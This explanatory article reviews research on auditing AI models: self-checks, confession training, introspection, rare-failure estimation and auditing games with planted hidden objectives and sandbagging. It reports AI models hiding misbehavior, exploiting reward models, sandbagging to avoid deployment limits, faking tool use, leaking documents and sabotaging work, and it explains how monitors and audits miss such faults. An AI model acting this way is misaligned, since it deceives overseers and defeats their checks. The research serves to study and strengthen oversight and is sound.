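Reviewers who never communicate can still make correlated errors. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 system* (pfd is the probability of failure on demand) recounts Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 explanation of why separately written programs fail together: some inputs are harder for every program. In an audit, some faults can likewise be harder for every reviewer to find. Suppose every reviewer finds the easiest 80% of a model's faults but has a 50% chance of missing each of the other 20%. Each reviewer then misses 10% of all faults on average. Two reviewers working separately both miss 20% × 25% = 5% on average, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.44. AI reviewers can also make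 correlated errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges.

This may give outside review an advantage even when the outsiders are less skilled. Suppose a company's team misses 10% of faults. If the company adds an equally good second team whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first team's, 5.5% of faults get past both. If it instead brings in an outsider who misses 30% of faults, but whose misses are independent of the company team's, 3% get past both. Nobody can calculate *p* or *r* exactly without a full list of the faults. An auditor can plant known faults and see who finds them, but the planted faults may be easier to find than the real ones.

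### What can break the calculation

The rule of three assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. Attackers don't choose their inputs at random, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it. Ordinary changes of wording can also matter a great deal. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. Qwen2.5-7B had an estimated 1 in 5,000 chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 45% chance for the worst rewording. Cryptographic results show that an adversary can plant some faults that no feasible amount of testing will find.

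Tests may also be less independent than they look. If an auditor runs 100 prompts 100 times each, and failure depends only on the prompt, the 10,000 results count as only 100 tests, and the ceiling is 3% instead of 0.03%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that assuming independence can make an assessor far too confident as clean tests pile up. If the assessor doubts the assumption, confidence can peak and then fall as the clean run continues, because a very long clean run can come from a repetitive set of tests as well as from a reliable system.

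The system must also stay the same. A new version, a new tool or a change in the developers' standing instructions to a model can introduce faults that earlier tests could not have revealed. Strictly, the count of clean tests then goes back to zero. Engineers can sometimes avoid starting over. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for reusing a self-driving car's clean record after an update. One of these methods assumes that the update was an improvement, and somebody has to justify that assumption.

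Finally, a test reveals a failure only if the grader recognizes it. If a grader catches only a fraction *s* of failures, the ceiling rises to 3/(*sn*), so a grader that misses half of them doubles it. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an AI judge's error rates can depend on the behavior it is reading, so a value of *s* measured on one agent doesn't generally carry over to another. A capable model that hides its misbehavior would lower *s* just when the auditor most needs to know its value.

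### Estimating rarer failures

Developers can make tests resemble actual use by building them from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with ChatGPT conversations from earlier models. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and used an AI grader to look for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as inventing a tool's results. They used the share of bad replies to predict how often the new model would misbehave after release.

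OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 forecasts for three models. The median error was a factor of 1.5. Among kinds of disallowed content whose rates changed by at least half, simulating deployment correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7.

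The results for GPT-5.4 were less impressive. The team fixed its final forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes. Overall, the forecasts did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst miss was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live system, which engineers may be able to fix.

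Simulation is also limited by sample size. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Detecting an unfamiliar kind of failure takes even more data. When Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehavior, they assumed that their audit would reliably detect a kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Under those assumptions, finding no new kinds would rule out only those that occur in more than 0.00286% of conversations, a threshold nearly seven times the upper bound from the rule of three.

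Researchers can extrapolate from test results to rarer failures. A query the model refused may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) work out this probability, *p*, for each test query and convert it into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to predict how dangerous the worst query would be in a much larger set.

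The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In their broader set of tests, the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time, which could lead a company to release an unsafe model. Most of the experiments also tracked the probability of one particular harmful sentence, and all of them drew the test queries and the "deployment" queries from the same source, a match that would not hold if attackers adapted to the model.

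Angell and colleagues use a different method, importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the change. If the unsafe version is 5,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. If half of 500 answers are harmful and each harmful answer has this weight, the estimated failure rate of the original model is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. In their experiments, this method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But they drew only 10,000 ordinary samples per query, so the comparison provides little check on estimates of much rarer failures.

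Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, went further by retraining the model itself to produce the rare event. They tested the method on events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as one in a billion. For certain events rarer than one in ten million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the retraining. The models were small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters, and the estimates were rough. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates for events this rare fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability on average.

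Importance sampling can also give an estimate that is too low, with no sign of the error in the samples. This can happen when a model can fail in two ways and the altered version almost never fails in the second way, because the samples will then probably contain only the first. Liu and colleagues avoid altering the model. They generate many replies in parallel, pause at intervals, and copy the unfinished replies that seem to be heading toward a failure. The copies share the original's statistical weight, so if one reply becomes ten, each counts for a tenth as much. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however they choose which replies to copy, although a poor choice makes individual estimates less reliable.

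Outside evaluators can use these methods only if they have enough access. Angell's and Yang's methods need the model's weights, and Liu's experiments use its internal activity to decide which replies to copy. Simulating deployment needs private conversations, although Williams and colleagues also tried it with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Using WildChat raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still low enough to be useful. An evaluator with black-box access could combine such public data with the extrapolation Jones and colleagues propose, but would have to sample each query many times to estimate its risk.

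## Experiments on AI models that check themselves

A model checking its own answer has the same knowledge and tendencies it had when writing it, so it may well miss its own mistakes. Developers still use self-checks because they cost little to run. For example, coding agents review their own changes before a programmer accepts them, and assistants judge whether an action they are about to take is safe. Researchers mostly test self-checks by planting or provoking a fault and seeing whether the model reports it.

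### Rating its own work

Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the action appears as its own. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (March 2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues compared how ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the same action in different positions in a conversation. In the baseline, the action appeared in a new conversation as text the user had pasted in. In the "previous turn" format, it appeared as the model's own earlier reply, which the user then asked it to rate. In the "same turn" format, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.

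The clearest results come from code. GPT-5 wrote patches (small changes to a program) for real software bugs, and each project's own tests showed which patches worked. GPT-5 then rated the patches for correctness. The researchers scored these ratings by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half. Perfect ratings score 1, and random ratings score 0.5.

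In a fresh conversation, GPT-5 scored 0.99, which means it put about one pair in 100 in the wrong order. The score fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and to 0.89, or 11 wrong pairs in 100, in the same-turn format. Most of the drop came from inflated ratings for broken patches, which a reviewer is supposed to catch.

When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same two formats, it scored 0.99 in both. The format alone therefore doesn't explain the drop, which also requires the rater to be the author. Developers can miss this problem because they often test a monitor (a model that watches for bad actions) on a fixed set of examples written by people or other models. A monitor could do almost perfectly on such a set and then do much worse on its own work after release.

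The bias also affected judgments of safety. The researchers hid instructions to do something insecure in code comments, and kept only the patches in which the model had followed them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it was presented as the model's own. In a simulation where an AI assistant could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when it had leaked the documents itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

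Simply telling the model that it had written the patch made little difference. Average ratings stayed within about half a point out of ten whether the prompt named the model, another model or nobody as the author. Varying how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating did not consistently change the bias. Every model showed the bias on some tasks but not on others. The tasks were short and simple, so the size of the effect in long agent sessions is unknown.

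An easy remedy is to move the action into a fresh conversation. GPT-5 could then separate good patches from bad ones almost perfectly without outside help.

*Self-preference*, a model's tendency to favor its own output, persists even in a fresh conversation. Khullar and colleagues recount earlier findings that GPT-4 can recognize its own writing, and that models give higher scores to text they find predictable, which includes their own. Self-preference can also be justified, since a strong model's answers may be better. To distinguish justified self-preference from bias, an auditor needs an independent way to know which answer is right.

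### The self-correction blind spot

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models fix an error, rather than how they rate it. Suppose the question is what 1 + 1 equals, and the conversation already contains the sentence "The answer is 3." Tsui put this sentence either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and let the model continue. The blind spot is

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

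A model that reaches the right answer after 80 of 100 errors by the user, but after only 28 of the same errors in its own reply, has a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. The errors ranged from wrong answers to trivial questions to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions. Lack of knowledge can't explain the gap, because the models could correct the same errors when the user made them.

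Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data made up mostly of polished answers in which nobody corrects a mistake. Training a small Llama model further on 5,306 examples rich in self-corrections cut its blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89% without any training. Reasoning models, which learn from long worked solutions full of such corrections, had small or negative blind spots. A negative blind spot means that the model corrected its own errors more often than the user's.

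This seems to conflict with the finding that more reasoning doesn't remove self-attribution bias. The difference may be due to the task, since Tsui's models could fix an error while still working on the answer, but Khullar's were rating finished work.

The 64.5% figure is also a poor guide to how much a fresh look would help in practice, because Tsui planted the errors. He ran a second test with errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When he presented these to the same models as someone else's work, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models missed the other 90% or so whether the work was presented as their own or as someone else's, perhaps because they didn't know enough to recognize them. If so, neither "Wait" nor a fresh conversation will help much with those errors, and the reviewer needs to know something the model doesn't.

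### Reporting internal states

A model might make up for this if it could report on its own internal activity, which an evaluator with black-box access never sees. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this at Anthropic by planting a "thought" in the model:

1. He recorded the model's internal activity when someone asked it about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activity for other words. The remainder roughly represents the concept of dust.
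2. He told the model that researchers might inject a thought into it, and asked whether it detected one.
3. He added the "dust" pattern to its internal activity while it answered.

A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, said that it detected a thought, and named the right concept. It also had to report the detection before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it could have worked out the answer by reading its own output. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and location in the network. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection, although by the rule of three its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%. The injections also didn't make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so a general push toward "yes" doesn't explain the successes.

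The failures matter more for auditing. When Lindsey injected "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed." An auditor who relied on such reports would miss four out of five injected thoughts, even under the best conditions Lindsey found.

The wording of the prompt can greatly change the result. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters detected 0.3% of injections by default. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it detected 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. Even when the model denied an injection, the researchers found clear signs of detection in its internal activity, though these signs weakened in the last layers before the output. An auditor with white-box access could look for such signs instead of relying on the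 model's answers.

A model that can notice the concept of an ocean may still miss its own dangerous habits. Auditors usually want to know what a model will do, and in *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behavior. One of their nine evaluations measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, with a separate rate for each academic subject. Llama-3.3-70B wrongly predicted a rate of 0% in every subject.

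Across all nine evaluations and twelve model configurations, the average correlation between the models' predicted rates and their actual rates was 0.04, or almost zero. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. But the models did at least as well, at 0.28, when asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves. Averaging the measured behavior of other models gave 0.53 without using the model's own predictions. The frontier models in the study were no better than the smaller ones at predicting their own particular tendencies.

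The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was more flattering answers. Models put their own rates of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points below the rates they gave for AI agents in general. A company that asks its model whether it would misuse a tool is therefore likely to get a rosy description of an average AI system.

### Confessions

Reporting past behavior should be easier than predicting future behavior, because the model can refer to its own work. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how the company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubts.

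During training, a separate judge model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on a task therefore keeps any reward the cheating earned and can earn a second reward by admitting it. The judge rewards accounts that are well supported by evidence, so it can score a confession even when the truth about a case isn't available to it.

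The model might learn to fool this judge too. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that telling the truth is usually easier than keeping up a lie. Suppose an honest solution to a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, so the trick gets more reward on average. In its confession, the model might also fool the judge half the time by denying the trick. But it can point to the trick instead, and if the judge confirms such admissions more than half the time, confessing honestly gets more reward on average than lying.

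OpenAI tested this idea with a deliberately weak judge. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge caught fewer bad answers, but the confessions became more honest, even though the same judge scored them. By the end, they reported nearly every failure.

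The best-known result is a figure of 4.4%. OpenAI ran the model through a range of tests designed to provoke misbehavior, and on average it misbehaved and didn't confess in 4.4% of cases. It would be natural to conclude that the model confesses to 95.6% of its misbehavior, but that is a mistake. The 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. The share of misbehavior that goes unconfessed is

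P(no confession | misbehavior) = P(misbehavior and no confession) / P(misbehavior).

Suppose there are 1,000 cases, with unconfessed misbehavior in 44 of them. What this says about the model's honesty depends on how often it misbehaved:

| Cases with misbehavior | Confessed | Not confessed | Share of misbehavior not confessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 456 | 44 | 8.8% |
| 200 | 156 | 44 | 22% |
| 50 | 6 | 44 | 88% |

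A model that misbehaved in 44 cases and never confessed would also score 4.4%, so an outside reviewer should ask for all four counts: misbehavior with and without a confession, and good behavior with and without one. Even then, the counts describe behavior in tests meant to provoke misbehavior, not in ordinary use.

According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't recognize its mistake. That is reassuring, but the tests gave the model incentives to misbehave in its answer and no special reason to lie in its confession. OpenAI also designed the method, trained the model and ran the tests itself, on a small scale, and calls the work a proof of concept.

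In their January 2026 follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a somewhat improved round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made its confessions more likely to state clearly that it had failed an objective, rather than express uncertainty. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, because its confessions rarely contained false admissions even before training.

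The exception was sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The model was told that scoring above 50% would stop its deployment. After training, clear confessions became less common. In most of these cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues consider these cases borderline. But a safety auditor needs to know the motive, because otherwise a model that hides a dangerous ability looks like one that lacks it.

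OpenAI also compared confessions with the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In many cases, a monitor that read the confession did worse than one that read the chain of thought. Some of those tests checked whether a hint had influenced the answer, which confessions aren't meant to report because it isn't wrongdoing. Confessions may become more useful if future models reason less in writing, since OpenAI found that confessions still worked when the model wrote no chain of thought.

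### A model trained to conceal

The strongest evidence for self-auditing comes from a model trained to lie. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) used a copy of a test model that Anthropic had designed for auditing experiments. Training had given the model odd habits, such as adding irrelevant country populations in parentheses, to suit a fictional bias in the system that scored its answers. Further training had taught it to deny all this. When the researchers asked it to review its own answers, it admitted to none of the bad ones.

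Dietz and colleagues then trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights that they could switch on and off. It stayed off while the model answered, so it couldn't affect the answer. Afterward, the researchers switched it on and had the model review what it had written. With the adapter on, the model flagged 96.6% of the answers that showed one of the odd habits, and wrongly flagged 4.7% of the clean ones. An ordinary Llama model that hadn't learned the habits flagged only 46.1% of the same bad answers.

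The self-audit probably did better because it had information the outside reader lacked. A population figure in parentheses looks harmless to someone who doesn't know about the fictional bias, but the reviewing version often named the bias behind it. It also didn't need training on similar cases, since a version trained without any examples related to gaming the scoring system still flagged 96.3%.

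Half of the test answers were bad, so these rates would be less impressive in ordinary use, where bad answers are rarer. If only 100 answers in 100,000 were bad, the same reviewer would catch about 97 of them and wrongly flag about 4,700 good ones, so only one flag in 50 would be correct. The researchers also trained each version only once and reported the best result from two to four wordings of the review request. The outside reviewer in this comparison was a single model reading answers, which is a much weaker check than a team of auditors with tools and time to search for planted faults.

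An outside evaluator with full access to the weights could run this kind of self-audit instead of the company, by training the adapter and asking the questions. This would combine the model's knowledge of itself with an outsider's independence. The evaluator would still need training examples in which the model misbehaved and knew it, and Dietz and colleagues regard finding them as the main difficulty.

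### Honesty can change with retraining

A good result for one version of a model may not hold for the next. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small Qwen model 20 times with the same procedure. The task was to combine four numbers into an expression that equals a target, and the model was rewarded only for solving it. The 20 versions were about equally capable, solving 34% to 49% of the problems, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%.

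Tiny differences were enough to cause this. In another experiment, the researchers kept the data and the random seed the same and changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects rounding. Admission rates still ranged from 19% to 85%. So if a company retrains a model and its benchmark scores stay the same, it can't assume that the model is as honest about its failures as before.

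Rewarding the desired behavior directly might make it more stable. When Feng and colleagues trained the model to use a polite phrase without a rule for when to use it, how often it appeared varied from 0% to 90% between versions. When they tied the phrase to a visible marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 versions followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. Confession training rewards honesty directly, but the experiment didn't test it. The researchers found that a penalty for drifting from the original model's behavior on failed problems made admissions much more consistent, though the small models also solved fewer problems.

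Most of these models were far smaller than the ones companies sell, but concealment also occurs in larger models. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes and making up data (Constantin, 2026, *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*).

### Faults that nobody thought to induce

These experiments measured catch rates only for faults the researchers already knew about. Tsui inserted the wrong answers, Khullar and colleagues hid the insecure instructions, and OpenAI picked the kinds of misbehavior it wanted to provoke. The 96.6% catch rate for planted habits therefore can't be applied to faults that nobody has thought of.

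Confessions have the same limitation in use. Barak and colleagues note that a model might confess honestly to what people ask about but not to things "we did not know to ask for." They think a chain of thought is more likely to reveal such surprises because it doesn't follow a fixed form.

Rewarding a model for honesty also can't reveal a fault it doesn't recognize. Suppose a model learned a drug dose from guidelines that doctors have since withdrawn. It recommends that dose, then honestly reports that it followed every instruction. A judge model trained on the same guidelines would score the confession as honest and accurate, but a pharmacist with the current guidelines would see the mistake.

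## Experiments on outside auditors of AI models

To measure how often outside auditors catch faults, researchers need models whose faults they already know, so they plant the faults themselves. In an *auditing game*, one team trains a fault into a model, such as a bias toward one country's interests, and other people investigate the model without knowing what the fault is. Because the first team knows the fault, it can work out what share of the auditors found it, which nobody can do for an ordinary audit.

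### A model with a hidden objective

Anthropic ran the best-known game, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models, the systems that rate a model's answers during training, even where a high score and a good answer come apart. The training had three stages:

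1. The model learned from made-up documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a liking for chocolate in any recipe.
2. It practiced giving answers that exploited most of these biases.
3. It learned to keep the objective secret when someone asked about it.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated these stages, with some changes, on an open Llama model. The resulting model also exploited biases that the second stage had left out. This suggests it had learned the general aim of pleasing reward models, not just a list of habits.

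Four teams investigated the original model. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth had only black-box access and failed to find it despite extensive efforts. Marks spoke of teams spending "a few days" on such audits.

The fourth team's failure shows that researchers can question a model at length and still miss an objective that shapes its everyday answers. But a single case can't establish how often black-box audits fail, or even that limited access caused this failure. If access had no effect and exactly one of the four teams was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the black-box team. By the 5% convention behind the rule of three, three successes in three attempts are compatible with a success rate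 as low as 37%, and one failure in one attempt is compatible with a success rate as high as 95%.

The game also can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the training data, because the three successful teams had both. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that success "relied heavily on access to samples of the training data". An auditor with the weights but no data might have done little better than the fourth team.

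### Repeating the game with AI auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterward they know the answer, and skilled auditors are scarce. An AI agent can restart from the same state as often as researchers like. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal activity. It solved the hidden-objective game in 13% of runs, and often failed because it fixated on its first idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Both figures may overstate the agent's ability, since Anthropic had used the same game to develop it.

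A second agent, which held hundreds of conversations with a model at once, found 7 of 10 planted behaviors. It found them by producing many suspicious transcripts that a person then had to read.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test. It used 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as making up citations about AI safety or favoring Russia's geopolitical interests. The versions differed in how the researchers had trained in the behavior and how strongly they had trained the model not to confess it. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

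| Tools the agent had | Share of runs that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus unusual kinds of prompting that the agent had to run itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat, plus the same kinds of prompting with a helper model writing many prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Chat, plus reports from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a white-box tool that pushes the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

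The best tools in AuditBench were all black-box. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the hidden-objective game, because the AuditBench agents never saw any training data, so the benchmark didn't test what data would have added. "Black-box" here also includes more access than an ordinary user has. Some of the unusual prompts write the start of the model's reply or drop the chat format, and an evaluator with only a chat window can't do either.

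Some tools made the agent's results worse because it used them badly. The model the researchers had pushed toward honesty often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. In another case, Petri's summaries clearly described a model growing more enthusiastic over a conversation, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy and missed the planted behavior. A stronger agent would probably make better use of what its tools find, so these rates reflect the limits of a small model with a fixed budget more than those of auditing in general.

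The averages also hide large differences between faults. With chat alone, the agent found excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. With Petri's reports, the counts were 37 and 41. Although Petri made the agent worse overall, an audit combining both approaches could have done well on both faults. A weaker reviewer helps in the same way when its misses are independent of the first reviewer's.

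The models' training also made a large difference. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. White-box tools raised the success rate on the easiest type from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the hardest type, no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Marks told VentureBeat that if skilled auditors look for a hidden goal and find none, this "will provide some assurance". Detection rates make it possible to say how much. Let *q* be the chance, before the audit, that the model has a hidden fault, and let *d* be the chance that the audit finds such a fault. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the chance that a model with a clean result still has the fault is

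*q*(1 − *d*) / [*q*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *q*)].

With *q* = 10%, a clean result from an audit with a 35.5% detection rate lowers the chance to 6.7%. A detection rate of 58% lowers it to 4.5%, and a rate of 22.2% only to 8.0%. A clean result from auditors like these should therefore change a customer's mind only slightly. The assumption about false alarms is also generous. Every AuditBench model had something to find, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean model.

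### Models that underperform on purpose

The UK's AI Security Institute included clean models, which weren't hiding any ability, in its auditing game, and the auditors did badly on them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. A second team had to identify which ones. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours and could question the models and inspect their internal activity, but it couldn't train them.

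It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and cleared one of the sandbaggers, code-named Cedar, writing that it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

In the second phase, the auditors had 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct worked answer made its scores jump, and the team raised its estimate of the chance that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The auditors also became less suspicious of one honest model. But they ran out of time to try this training on the one task where the other sandbagger was underperforming. They had correctly suspected that model but stopped. Their final score was two out of five.

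Taylor and colleagues decline to give a detection rate because they had only one team of auditors and ten models, counting five from a practice game. That seems right, since the first-phase result doesn't show that the team did worse than chance. Someone flipping a coin for each model in that phase would get one or none right about 19% of the time.

The more useful finding, which the researchers confirmed after the game, is that training on one correct worked answer was enough to bring out the full ability of both sandbaggers. This training sometimes raised honest models' scores too, so a jump in the score doesn't prove sandbagging. But an evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help build a weapon can use the higher score without settling whether the lower one was deliberate. The evaluator does need permission to train the model, which ordinary black-box access doesn't include.

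Auditors do far better when the model doesn't hide its behavior. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data, but not to conceal it. They mixed these with two harmless versions. The auditing tool Petri ran about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher then had two hours to judge the results and classified all five versions correctly.

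Petri's summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The tool had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they meant to do harm, but left it out when condensing thousands of conversations into a summary. The researcher found this evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself. An outside evaluator who receives only a summary of a company's automated tests could miss similar evidence.

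The researcher was Samuel Bowman, an Anthropic employee who does similar work in the company's real audits, so the game tested a company self-audit. Like an outsider, he did not know the answer, but he was not independent of the company.

### The case for deeper access, and the case against

In early 2024, before any of these games, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argued that outside auditors needed more access than they were getting. Publicly known voluntary outside audits had mostly relied on black-box access. One reason it gave was that there are far too many possible inputs to try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses shape the results. Black-box auditors also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, they can't tell whether the model itself is safe or a filter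 blocked its answer.

White-box access allows stronger methods. An auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model toward a harmful answer, instead of finding them by trial and error, and can retrain the model to see whether dangerous knowledge remains beneath its refusals. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may flatter its users' politics. Black-box tests can only provide examples of conversations in which it didn't. Finding no trace in the model's internal activity of whether the user was liberal or conservative would be much better evidence, because a model can't adjust its answers to a difference it doesn't represent.

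They also ask for *outside-the-box* access, which means training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results. The hidden-objective game best supports this request, and the UK game supports access for retraining. AuditBench gives weaker support for tools that read a model's internals. White-box access can hurt an audit in practice if the auditor relies on a misleading tool and neglects a simple one, even though the auditor can still run every black-box test.

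Companies mainly worry about leaks. A stolen model would expose its developer's trade secrets, and criminals could run it without safeguards. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google argued instead that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

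To prevent leaks, Casper and colleagues propose much the same safeguards as Charnock and colleagues: remote analysis on the company's own servers, secure rooms, and contracts with penalties for disclosure. They add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies constantly recruit one another's researchers. This is a fair point about trade secrets, but it is less reassuring about remote analysis, because they concede that nobody has yet designed an interface that is flexible, comprehensive and secure at once.

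*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box testing should be the required minimum because it gives direct evidence of how the system behaves, works for any type of model, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper's position, since a required minimum may still not be enough.

### When the judge makes the same mistakes

If AI agents are to do the auditing, a company could have another developer's model examine its own. The two models may still share blind spots. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap beyond what chance would produce. Their measure builds on an older one,

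κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82%. If they actually match on 91%, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of questions. The formula for correlated reviewers gives the same figure for a correlation of 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probabilities the models assign to each answer.

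The researchers then had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Some of this correlation is legitimate, since good models resemble good judges. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model right 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the test, however, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

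A likely reason is that a judge that shares the model's false belief marks the false answer as correct. The study can't prove this, because it shows only a correlation and the researchers had no way to make a model less similar without also making it worse.

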